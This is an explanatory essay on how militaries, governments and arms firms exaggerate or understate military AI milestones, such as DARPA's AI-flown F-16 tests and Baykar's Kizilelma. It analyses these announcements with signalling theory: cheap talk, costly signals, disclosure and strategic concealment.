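# Exaggeration and understatement in public announcements of military AI milestones

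## What is announced, by whom and to whom

Armed forces, governments and arms companies regularly announce military artificial intelligence (AI) milestones to the public, such as software flying a fighter jet, a drone shooting down a target or an AI tool speeding up the bombing in a war. Outsiders often have little other evidence, since test data and combat records mostly stay secret. But the announcers usually have aims besides informing the public, which may include deterring a rival, defending a budget, selling an aircraft or calming critics. Any of these aims can leave readers believing that a system does more or less than it really does.

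Readers also infer things that an announcement does not state. On 16 July DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, published a press release headed "DARPA, U.S. Air Force fly AI-controlled F-16", with the words "historic" and "operational fleet" in the line below. Someone who stops there may well picture an empty cockpit, a mock fight and a jet close to entering service, but the text supports none of this. The F-16 was a flying testbed. Pilots stayed in the cockpit to monitor the AI agent (the program that flew the aircraft) and could switch between human and AI control. The advance was a kit that lets software operate the flight controls and sensors of a standard F-16 without changes to the jet's core software. This matters to the research programme because earlier AI flights had depended on a single specially built aircraft. The programme manager, Brigadier General James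 Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it. DARPA did not say how many flights took place, which manoeuvres the aircraft performed or how many times a pilot took over.

The trade press described the same flights more carefully. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, summarized them as "human-on-the-loop" testing of "AI-capable" F-16s. DARPA had used almost the same qualifiers, but further down the page.

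### Exaggeration, understatement and four ways to mislead

An announcement is any public statement, release, display, briefing or court filing about what a military AI system did or can do. It is an exaggeration if it leaves its audience with a higher estimate of a capability than the full facts warrant, even if every sentence in it is true. An announcement, denial or silence is an understatement if it leaves the audience with a lower estimate of a capability, or of the machine's role, than the full facts warrant.

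Both definitions compare the estimate people hold after the announcement with the one they would hold if they had also seen the test logs. Neither depends on intent, so an honest engineer can exaggerate by accident. Both do depend on the audience. DARPA's heading probably misleads a newspaper reader who reads no further, but it hardly misleads a test pilot who reads the captions. Outsiders seldom have the full facts, so most verdicts on recent announcements are provisional.

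A sender can mislead with a false statement or with a true one that invites a false inference. DARPA would have made a false statement if it had written that the F-16 flew with nobody aboard, and a single photograph could have exposed it. The second kind is safer for the sender, and the phrase "AI-controlled F-16" comes close to it. A polished software demonstration can mislead in a similar way. In 2023 the data company Palantir published a video in which an analyst questions an AI assistant about a battlefield and receives proposed courses of action. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the scenario illustrated capabilities that were still planned. A viewer could easily have taken them for working features.

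When an announcement omits test conditions, readers can't properly judge the result. A press release can use the same sentence for a missile that hit a dodging target on the first attempt and one that hit a target flying straight on the tenth. Sometimes there is no announcement at all. On a natural reading, Pentagon policy does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no report contradicts that. But as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out, the department has never directly stated that it is not deploying any. People on each side of the argument can interpret that silence to fit what they already believe.

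### Four kinds of announcement

Many announcements report a capability demonstration, which is a display or test staged at least partly to change how others view one's military strength. In May 2024, the US Air Force's civilian head, Frank Kendall, rode in an F-16 while AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). A demonstration shows that something worked at least once under conditions the sponsor chose, which is often less than the headline suggests.

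A claim to be first also ranks the announcer against its competitors. The Turkish drone maker Baykar wrote in *KIZILELMA Successfully Completes First Firing Tests From Its Internal Weapons Bay* that on 29 November 2025 its Kizilelma drone became the first "unmanned fighter aircraft" to destroy a "jet-powered aerial target" with a missile fired from beyond visual range. Each qualifier reduces the number of competitors. Eight months later an American drone also fired a radar-guided missile, and a press report by Udinmwen (2026), *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*, called that a "world first" too. Both claims can be true if their categories differ enough. In November 2026 Baykar announced the world's first operational uncrewed fighter, after three Kizilelmas had passed acceptance tests. Newdick (2026), in *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational*, thought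 the claim depended on definitions and noted that it remains unclear how far the aircraft can find and engage an enemy by itself.

An attribution claim credits AI with a military result, and so implies a comparison with what would have happened without AI. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, which was running the US air campaign against Iran, said in a video that AI tools turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He did not identify any system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Outsiders cannot check the comparison without knowing which system did which task.

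In the same video Cooper assured viewers that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Such assurances lower the listener's estimate of how much the machine decides, while attribution claims raise the estimate of how much it contributes. Both can be true, but how well they fit together depends on how long a person spends on each decision and what that person can see. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign "remains unclear".

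### Senders and audiences

The announcements in these examples came from a research agency, a service secretary, a field commander and two companies. Ministers and state media also make them, and state media may be the only channel in countries with no independent defence press. Journalists relay announcements rather than make them, but they choose the headline, which is all most people read.

The audiences want different things. Rivals look for threats and weaknesses, while allies ask whether a partner can protect them or sell them something useful. Legislators decide on funding. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System, its main AI software for intelligence and targeting, and a related battle-management platform, according to CSIS. Investors and export customers follow companies, and Baykar's account of its missile test is immediately followed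 by a passage headed "Export champion". Timing can also hint at the intended audience. Northrop Grumman's "first fully autonomous flight" of a combat drone came weeks after the US Air Force said it wanted 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). The schedule may have had nothing to do with the budget, but a company in that position still has a strong reason to publicise the flight.

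More recently, courts have become an audience. Anthropic, whose Claude model the US military reportedly used in the Iran campaign, sued the Defense Department in 2026 after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In such a case, each side's filings about what the model does are also announcements, under legal constraints that a press office does not face.

Cooper's three accounts of the same war suggest how much the setting can matter. In his March video to the public, he credited AI with speed. At a Pentagon briefing in April, he again praised AI and said that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. In May, his *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) credited cheap attack drones, regional partners and "innovation", and did not name AI.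 The omission may not have been deliberate, since the statement covers a whole region and his own command had built the drone programme. But a legislator who read only the May statement would have inferred a much smaller role for AI in the war than someone who had watched the March video.

Most public statements reach all of these audiences at once. A government that wants a rival to fear its machines and its own citizens to trust its officers has to persuade both audiences with the same statement. Whether either audience should believe it depends partly on how much a false claim would harm the government.

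### The technical terms

Most of what militaries call AI in combat is decision support, meaning software that gathers information and ranks or proposes options while a person formally decides. In Maven, image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box. The user picks one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack. RUSI lists other uses of AI in the targeting cycle, including merging intelligence sources, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. The degree of automation differs between them.

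*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may track them, rank them and time the shot. Both definitions concern the use of force, so the phrase "fully autonomous flight" can mislead. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself may have no control over weapons.

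A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot strike until a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" proceeds unless a supervisor steps in. The difference often depends more on settings and orders than on hardware. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", although its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. Contractors, according to the same analysis, tend to describe products in whatever terms win contracts. DARPA uses "human-on-the-loop" differently in its F-16 tests, where it refers to a pilot who supervises how the software flies.

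Many of the programs that fly aircraft in these tests learned by reinforcement learning. Over a very large number of attempts, the program tries actions, receives numerical scores, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers do most of this in simulation, where crashes do no damage and a computer can run many fights at once. But simulators simplify the world. A simulator may give the program the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to estimate from imperfect sensors, and the program can learn to exploit quirks of the simulated physics that don't apply to real jets. A live flight tests whether the skill carries over to a real aircraft, usually under safety limits that make the fight less intense than real combat.

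The task also changes with distance. In a classic dogfight, fighters manoeuvre within visual range of each other for a shot, and quick, precise flying matters a lot. Beyond visual range, crews fire at radar contacts many miles away. They have to work out who is there and what the other side intends, often as part of a group. Success at close range is therefore weak evidence about long-range combat, the subject of DARPA's next research programme.

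A successful demonstration is several steps short of a usable weapon: repeated tests under harder conditions, a production contract, delivery to a unit that works out tactics, and finally fielding, the delivery of a working system to ordinary units for regular use. Under the Pentagon's directive, fielding is also distinct from "testing, exercises, or experiments", though a weapon counts as fielded once it is available for operational use, however few exist. Two American combat drones are well past demonstration but not yet fielded. The Air Force ordered production in June 2026, and in September the first aircraft went to an experimental unit that is still developing tactics for them. A budget label can also sound like a bigger achievement than it is. When the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered in March 2026 that Maven become a "program of record", he promised it a lasting place in the budget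 but did not show that it works.

### Why AI is harder to judge than a missile

A foreign analyst can learn a good deal about a missile force without anyone's cooperation. An article in War on the Rocks, drawing on a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, notes that missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Measurement can resolve even hard cases. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted.

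AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the combustion engine than a missile, as CNAS (2021) put it. Inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that separate permitted computations from prohibited ones, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a proposal for outside inspections that would establish only whether a system contains any AI and what that AI could control. They would not assess how good the AI is, which can change with the next software update.

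Performance also depends heavily on conditions. A missile's range varies somewhat with the weather, but a target-recognition program may do very well on clear daytime video and badly in smoke, or against a decoy its developers never considered. The Pentagon lists jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, and according to the Department of Defense's summary of its policy, weapons must be shown to work "under realistic conditions". Sponsors do not always know how well their systems perform, so some exaggerations are probably sincere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes how gaps in testing and too much trust in a system's output can hide its failures from the people who use it. Vague language makes exaggerations harder to catch. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised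 National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) count loose definitions and unspecified uses among the obstacles to judging whether AI systems deserve trust.

Human involvement is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. At DARPA's tests, an observer on the ground would have seen the F-16 fly the same turn whether the pilot or the software was in control. An Altius drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not. The evidence is in control logs and operating procedures, which the announcing organization holds.

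The Carnegie Endowment estimated in August 2026 that fielding autonomous drones in large numbers would require a huge expansion of manufacturing and as yet nonexistent substitutes for Chinese components, and that using the drones to full effect would require new doctrine, training and supply lines. Factories, contracts and exercises leave traces that outsiders can follow, but these traces are better evidence of how many drones a military can field than of how well the drones' software chooses targets.

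## When an announcement carries information

An outsider who cannot see a system's control logs has to judge it largely by what its owner chooses to show. An announcement is evidence that the system works only if the owner could not have made the same announcement about a system that didn't work, or would have lost by trying. Economists and political scientists have worked out when these conditions hold, mostly using job applicants and states in crisis as examples.

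### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver, who knows what the sender wants and allows for it, makes a decision that affects them both. The sender never reports the exact truth, only a range that contains it. The receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

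A version of the standard example shows why. Suppose a drone's reliability could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A legislature wants to fund the drone according to its true reliability, while the air force wants funding as if the reliability were 0.1 higher. The legislature cannot trust exact figures, because the air force would add 0.1 to each. But it can believe the air force if the only reports are "poor" for anything below 0.3 and "good" for anything above. It funds a "poor" drone as if its reliability were 0.15 and a "good" one as if it were 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the drone's true reliability is 0.2, the air force wants funding for 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the air force truthfully reports "poor". If the air force wanted an extra 0.25 or more, no report would carry any information.

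In this example "good" covers more than twice as wide a range as "poor", so an admission of weakness narrows the estimate more than praise does. By that reasoning, General Valpiani's remark that "many hard questions remain" about AI in combat is probably more informative than the word "historic" in the same DARPA press release. But DARPA exists to fund research, so it also has some interest in pointing to unanswered questions.

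Costless statements can convey more information when the parties are bargaining over more than one issue. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, modelled a crisis in which two states bargain over two issues, and found that costless signals could change beliefs dramatically. The states in his model signal what they would fight for, and it is unclear whether the result also applies to claims about what a machine can do.

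Lying usually has drawbacks for the sender. An audit may catch the lie, false figures take work to prepare, and many people dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that when these drawbacks are real but not large enough to prevent lying, almost every sender claims to be better than it is. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who told the plain truth would seem worse than it is. Kartik compares this with stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they rate. The larger the drawbacks, the smaller the exaggeration. But claims can only go so high, so the best senders and somewhat weaker ones make the same top claim, and readers cannot tell them apart by their words.

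In Kartik's model, inflated claims mislead nobody on average because the receiver knows how much to discount them. A specialist who reads defence press releases every week probably knows this, but a newspaper reader probably doesn't.

### The separating condition

A costly signal is an act that would cost more for a sender who lacks the capability or intention it signals than for one who has it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the idea for employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be. In his example, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching level *y* costs weaker applicants *y* in money and effort, and stronger ones half as much. If employers set the level at 1.5, reaching it raises an applicant's pay by 1 but costs a stronger applicant 0.75 and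 a weaker one 1.5. Only the stronger applicants get the education, so it identifies them even if it has taught them nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a military that wants others to believe in its AI. Let B be what a sender gains from being believed, c₁ the cost of showing the capability for a sender who has it, and c₂ the cost of the same act for a sender who lacks it. The act is informative when

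c₁ < B < c₂

With B = 10, c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 15, the capable sender gains 6 by acting and the incapable one would lose 5. Only the capable sender acts, so observers who see the action can believe that the sender is capable. With a press release for which c₁ = c₂ = 1, both senders would gain 9 if readers believed it, so readers shouldn't treat it as evidence of capability.

Suppose a public trial costs 1 to stage and a failure in front of witnesses costs 20 in reputation and lost orders. A capable system that fails 15% of the time has an expected cost of 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4. An incapable one that fails 70% of the time has an expected cost of 1 + 0.70 × 20 = 15. The whole difference comes from the risk of failing in public. A sponsor that runs its trials in private and publishes only a success avoids that risk. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal, because even an incapable system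 will succeed after three or four attempts on average, and its sponsor can easily afford them at a cost of 1 each.

An expensive display need not be informative. A fly-past of drones costs a great deal, but it costs about the same whether their target-recognition software is good or bad. When Frank Kendall rode in an F-16 under AI control, a faulty program would have put him in more danger than a sound one, so the ride was some evidence that the program was sound. Any pilot on board who could take over would have reduced this difference in danger, making the evidence weaker.

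The condition also depends on the stakes. If B rises from 10 to 20, the incapable sender will also accept the cost of 15, and the trial no longer separates the two. The gain may differ between senders. A healthy programme may gain 10 from a convincing trial, whereas one that faces cancellation may gain 18. The struggling programme then has good reason to attempt a trial that it will probably fail. A demonstration that would be convincing in an ordinary budget year is therefore weaker evidence when the programme's survival is at stake.

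All this assumes that senders know how good their systems are. A sponsor who sincerely overrates a system will enter it in a hard public trial and be surprised by the result. Outsiders still learn from the result if they can see it, but they learn nothing from the sponsor's willingness to enter the trial.

### Bluffing and exposure

Even a press release can be risky for a bluffer if the truth may come out later. Let *k* be the cost of making the announcement, *p* the chance of exposure and F the penalty that follows. Bluffing pays as long as

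B > k + p × F

Take B = 10, k = 1 and F = 20. The expected loss is 1 + 4 = 5 with a 20% chance of exposure and 1 + 10 = 11 with a 50% chance, so the bluff is worthwhile only in the first case. The break-even chance of exposure is 45%. This assumes that the bluffer keeps the gain of 10 even after exposure, as an air force might if the legislature has already passed its budget. If exposure also wipes out the gain, the break-even chance falls to 30%.

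The chance of exposure is often low for military AI because the sender holds most of the evidence. The penalty depends on the kind of deception. A plain falsehood may bring the full 20, but a sender who publishes a true sentence and leaves out the test conditions can defend every word, so the penalty may be only 5. Even if exposure is certain, that sender loses at most 1 + 5 = 6, which is less than the 10 it gains.

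Some settings make a false announcement more likely to be exposed, or make exposure more damaging. A foreign air force that buys a drone will soon find out how it flies, and will remember when the maker offers the next model. A court can punish a party for a false statement in a filing. Repetition should also encourage accuracy. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy, so the cost of education makes their signals credible instead. Defence ministries and arms companies make announcements year after year, so they do have reputations to lose, but the official who approves a release may have moved on by the time anyone checks it.

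### Evidence that is hard to fake

Observers can also look for evidence that the sender did not produce for them. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, distinguished signals from indices. According to *Robert Jervis*, Jack Snyder's profile of his work, an actor can send signals of its intentions "on the cheap", while indices of its likely behaviour are too costly to fake or too integral to what the actor is. Observers trust indices because they think the sender cannot easily manipulate them.

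Spence borrowed the terms "signal" and "index" from Jervis but changed their meanings slightly. Spence's signals are traits, such as education, that a job applicant can change, usually at a cost. His indices are traits, such as age, that nobody can change at will. A signal in Jervis's sense is therefore close to cheap talk, while one in Spence's sense can be very costly.

Wreckage on a battlefield, aircraft in satellite photographs and footage filmed by the other side are fairly good evidence of what a force owns and uses, but not of how its software performs. A drone that hits a tank may have found it by itself or been steered by a remote pilot until impact, and the wreckage may not show which.

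Trust in an index can also be misplaced. Jervis studied how states manipulate indices, and a state has reason to manipulate an index once it learns that others rely on it. A government that knows foreign analysts count its drones in satellite images can put mock-ups on the runway. Cockpit video works as an index only as long as viewers believe that nobody selected or altered it.

### When results can be proved

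In other cases, the sender can prove its results or withhold them, but cannot fake them. Kartik traces the theory of such cases to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. They found that silence may reveal everything the sender is withholding.

Suppose five developers have target-recognition programs with hit rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. A buyer knows these five figures but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, the buyer assumes the average, 50%, for each. The developers at 90% and 70% therefore gain by publishing, which lowers the buyer's estimate for the other three to 30%. The developer at 50% then gains by publishing, and after that so does the one at 30%. Only the worst developer stays silent, and the buyer correctly infers that its hit rate is 10%. Economists call this process unravelling.

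If this reasoning held for military AI, nobody would need to demand test results, because every developer but the worst would volunteer them. One reason it fails is that published results can show a rival where a system breaks down. Suppose five developers have hit rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and each considers this harm as bad as a 25-point drop in the buyer's estimate of its hit rate. The developer at 90% still publishes. So does the one at 70%, because the buyer would otherwise assume it had the 40% average of the remaining four. The developer at 50% would gain only 20 points over the remaining average of 30%, so it stays silent, as do the two below it. If the harm were equivalent to 45 points, nobody would publish, and the buyer would learn nothing from silence.

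Outsiders may also doubt whether the developer is free to speak. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the Pentagon's Special Access Programs, which set security rules for its most sensitive technologies. The Secretary of Defense can limit information about some of these programmes to a few senior members and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. An office under such rules stays silent about both good and bad results.

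Secrecy rules change the five-developer example a great deal, even if publication costs nothing. Suppose there are many developers at each of the five levels, and half of those at each level are barred from publishing. Of the rest, those with hit rates of 90%, 70% and 50% publish, while those at 30% and 10% stay silent, and readers cannot tell them from the developers who are barred. The silent developers then have an average hit rate of about 41%, not far below the 50% average of the whole group. When the US military staged a dogfight between an AI-controlled F-16 and a human pilot and did not announce who won, readers could not tell whether it was withholding an embarrassing result or following ordinary secrecy rules.

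Unravelling also requires proof that the audience can check. Patell and Guest note that the tools for verifying what an AI system can do are still at an early stage, and that verification is harder when developers want to keep some of their methods secret. A press release that gives a hit rate without supporting evidence does not provide such proof. Proving an absence is harder still, because a government that says it has no AI system with a certain capability has to show both that its known systems lack it and that it has no unknown ones.

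Silence is better evidence when the agency normally publishes its results. An agency that released scores for five trials but withholds them for the sixth was free to discuss the programme, at least until recently. A change in the secrecy rules could still explain the missing scores.

### Costly signals in AI policy

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, brought costly signals into the study of international crises, where one state cannot directly observe how much another cares about the dispute. He distinguished tying hands, in which leaders make a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking, from sinking costs, in which they pay for something now, such as mobilizing troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more mechanisms by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later actions change that cost. CSET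 applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
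| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Quek also ran experiments on how people respond. All four mechanisms made a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did better than a costless statement when the cost was low. This is evidence about what convinces observers, which may differ from what should convince them.

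CSET mainly argues that governments could use such signals to avoid dangerous misreadings of each other's AI policies. Its three case studies cover military AI, AI that respects democratic values, and companies' release of language models. CSET also notes that openness meant as a signal conflicts with security and privacy, and that officials may misread a signal if they lack the background to judge the technology. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, policymakers must decide whether to "conceal or reveal" a capability, and also how to reveal it and through which channels.

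Companies can send signals on a state's behalf without meaning to. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest take up a harder problem than CSET does. They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival, and that those states might go to war to stop it. It is far from certain that such an advantage is possible, but fear of it could be dangerous anyway. In this scenario, Washington would want to convince rivals that it would hold back.

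Sunk costs fail here because they do not meet the separating condition. Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States worse off by 5. A government that really would hold back gains 5 from being believed, because it avoids the war. An aggressive government also avoids the war and gets the chance to dominate its rivals, which it values at, say, 10, so it gains 15. The signal's cost is the same for both. The aggressive government will therefore accept any cost that the restrained one will, and rivals learn nothing from seeing either of them do so. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

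A penalty that applies only if a state breaks its word is more promising. One proposal in *Demonstrating Restraint* is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country the United States has little control over, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But the penalty would have to exceed the gain from domination, which might be enormous. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a standard example of cheap talk, though they think these provide some noisy evidence. They are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are unsure what American AI can do and how the United States would use it, because a modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent a war.

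### Intent and capability

Fearon, CSET, and Patell and Guest all write mainly about intentions. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers a penalty for failing to keep a promise or carry out a threat. A claim that a drone can find a hidden tank involves neither, so one could object that their work applies little to it.

The objection is right about sunk costs. A government that spends billions on autonomous aircraft shows that it wants them badly, and perhaps that it believes in them. The spending doesn't show that they work, because the money is gone whether they do or not. Spending can also change the capability it is supposed to reveal. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilization both costs money and improves a state's chance of winning, and found that bluffing becomes possible when a model includes both effects. Investment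 in drones is similar, in that a state may announce a capability it does not yet have and then use the resulting budget to build it.

The underlying theory also applies to capabilities. Spence's employers want to know what applicants can do, and a signal separates able applicants from less able ones when only the able find it worth sending. The same condition applies to weapons. Tying hands also has a counterpart for capabilities. Quek recalls that Spence later described a "contingent contract", in which the seller's terms depend on a quality that the buyer can observe afterwards. For example, a drone maker could accept payment only for aircraft that pass the customer's own tests. A maker that expected its aircraft to fail would not offer this.

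Capability is in one way easier to establish than intent, because a trial under conditions that outsiders choose can show it directly. Capability also tends to last longer than intent. Patell and Guest show how quickly trust can collapse if a government's aims may change. In their model, a rival refrains from attack only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no higher than the rival's losses from war divided by its losses from domination. If it would lose 5 from war and 50 from domination, it attacks when the risk exceeds 10%. A working missile still works after an election, but military AI offers less assurance because an update can change its performance.

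Other claims about military AI concern how forces will use it, which testing the system cannot prove. Admiral Cooper's assurance about human decisions, for example, is a promise that a new order could undo overnight. The work on intentions applies directly to such claims, and the relevant questions are who would find out about a breach and what consequences it would have.

Efforts to show restraint can also reveal capability. Washington could try to demonstrate restraint by tightening oversight of secret AI weapons or amending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but Patell and Guest warn that rivals might take either step as a hint that the United States has, or will soon have, new AI capabilities worth regulating. Lonergan (2025) explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a state that wants to deter must convey capability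 and resolve, and also convince its rival that compliance will bring safety. She argues that the opacity of AI and the incentives to keep it secret make it especially hard for a state to signal its capabilities by displaying them.

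## Why states and companies reveal, conceal or overstate what they have

A secret weapon cannot deter a rival that does not know it exists. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation after a surprise attack, but for some time kept it secret from other countries (Mahnken, *Selective Disclosure*, 2020). During that time, Perimetr could not discourage such an attack. A rival that does not know about a weapon may also overrate its own chances and start a war. Evan Montgomery argues in *Signals of Strength* (2019) that deterrence can require states to demonstrate their capabilities. The need is probably greatest for new technologies such as AI, which have little combat record for a rival to study.

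Demonstrating a military AI system helps rivals prepare for it, so a state with a working system has to weigh what it gains by showing it against what it loses. A state without one may try to get the same gain by bluffing.

### What a state can afford to show

A new tank remains useful after an enemy learns about it, but a cyberattack may become useless once the enemy repairs the software flaw it exploits. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long call capabilities that depend on secrecy "clandestine". *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) argues that such capabilities are hard to use for deterrence, because a rival may not believe a claim without proof, and proof may show the rival what to repair.

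Green and Long (2020) concluded in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. Long later presented the argument as a grid in the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). The examples below come from the 2017 article.

| | The rival could counter it quickly | The rival would need a long time |
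|---|---|---|
| The owner has no substitute | Conceal it. Example: CANOPY WING, an alleged US programme to disrupt Soviet command systems | Depends on the case |
| The owner has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal it. Example: US interception of Soviet air-defence radio, which Washington made public after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 |

The main case in their research is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States a warning of war that it could hardly get elsewhere. American officials kept the ability secret because they thought the Soviets could fix the weakness fairly easily, but a spy ring in the US Navy revealed it. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay in safer waters near home. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered some of the ability and believed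 that the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines even if they knew they needed them. Navy leaders then spoke much more openly about tracking, including to Congress. Long judged these disclosures fairly effective in shaping the late Cold War competition. Because the Navy leaders were describing a real ability, the case provides little evidence about whether a bluff would have worked.

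Long thinks peacetime is the best time to reveal a clandestine capability, because in a major war a state will simply use what it has, and in a crisis the rival may back down, repair the weakness and revive the dispute two years later. The Republic of Agora (2024) describes a formal model from CSIS that is more favourable to disclosure in a crisis. In that model, disclosure can replace direct military pressure, make a reckless rival more cautious, and compensate for battlefield setbacks elsewhere. Long's objection matters less if the state can secure its gain, perhaps in a treaty, before the rival finds a countermeasure.

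Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, replied to Green and Long by warning of the risk of technological diffusion. A rival that learns about a capability may copy it as well as counter it, and states outside the dispute may copy it too. In AI, competitors can learn from a demonstration that an approach works and is worth funding, even if the demonstration reveals no code.

A state can reduce these risks by showing what a weapon achieves while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and allegedly fed them false information about the technology. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly recommends that a navy with a new anti-ship missile reveal enough to convince others that it can hit ships at a certain distance,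 but withhold the technical data.

This is sensible for the owner but makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the owner has. A state with an excellent targeting program and good reasons to hide how it works may publish the same short video as a state whose program barely functions. The weaker system can also look stronger. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with missiles and guns in full view on deck, looked more formidable than American ships whose far better missiles sat inside the hull.

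### Disclosures meant to make a rival spend

Some disclosures are meant to provoke a rival into a costly response. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, describes three models of weapons development. In a standard programme, the government announces the weapon at the start and rivals watch the details emerge. In a classified programme, it hides the weapon or its main features to delay countermeasures, and later has to decide when to reveal them. In what he calls selective disclosure, it reveals something to make a rival react. The weapon need not be ready, and the government may never intend to field it.

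A demonstration might announce a real new capability, tempt a rival into research that leads nowhere, or get some last value out of an ageing system. Mahnken thinks that DARPA and the military laboratories probably have a stock of cancelled projects that the United States could use in such demonstrations. He notes that a demonstration can look from abroad like the unveiling of a secret programme or the start of an ordinary one.

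Mahnken would have officials ask, before they reveal a capability, how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how quickly the rival could respond and how much effort that would take. They should also ask how soon their own side could make the next advance. In a shorter article with the same title, Mahnken (2021) says states closely guard techniques such as code-breaking and electronic warfare because rivals can counter them quickly. A state with several follow-on options can risk revealing more than a state with few.

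The case for keeping military AI secret is mixed. If a cheap decoy can defeat a target-recognition program, its owner has good reason to keep it secret. But if the developers can retrain the program within days of encountering the decoy, the owner loses less by showing it. Outsiders who know neither how fragile the program is nor how fast its developers work can't tell which of these reasons explains an announcement or a silence.

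Mahnken also suggests hinting at capabilities that do not yet exist, or "may not exist at all", to complicate an enemy's planning and strengthen deterrence. Separately, he names autonomy, hypersonic weapons and directed energy as fields in which the United States might reveal that it is further ahead than rivals think, to provoke them into spending money on a response. That lead would be real, but rivals would struggle to distinguish the announcement from a bluff.

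The advice to hint at imaginary weapons has several problems. Mahnken published it, so Chinese and Russian analysts can read it and discount American hints. He wants the United States to be sceptical of rivals' weapons that seem "too good to be true", and rivals can be just as sceptical of American claims. A country that fears an imaginary drone swarm may also build air defences that work equally well against real aircraft.

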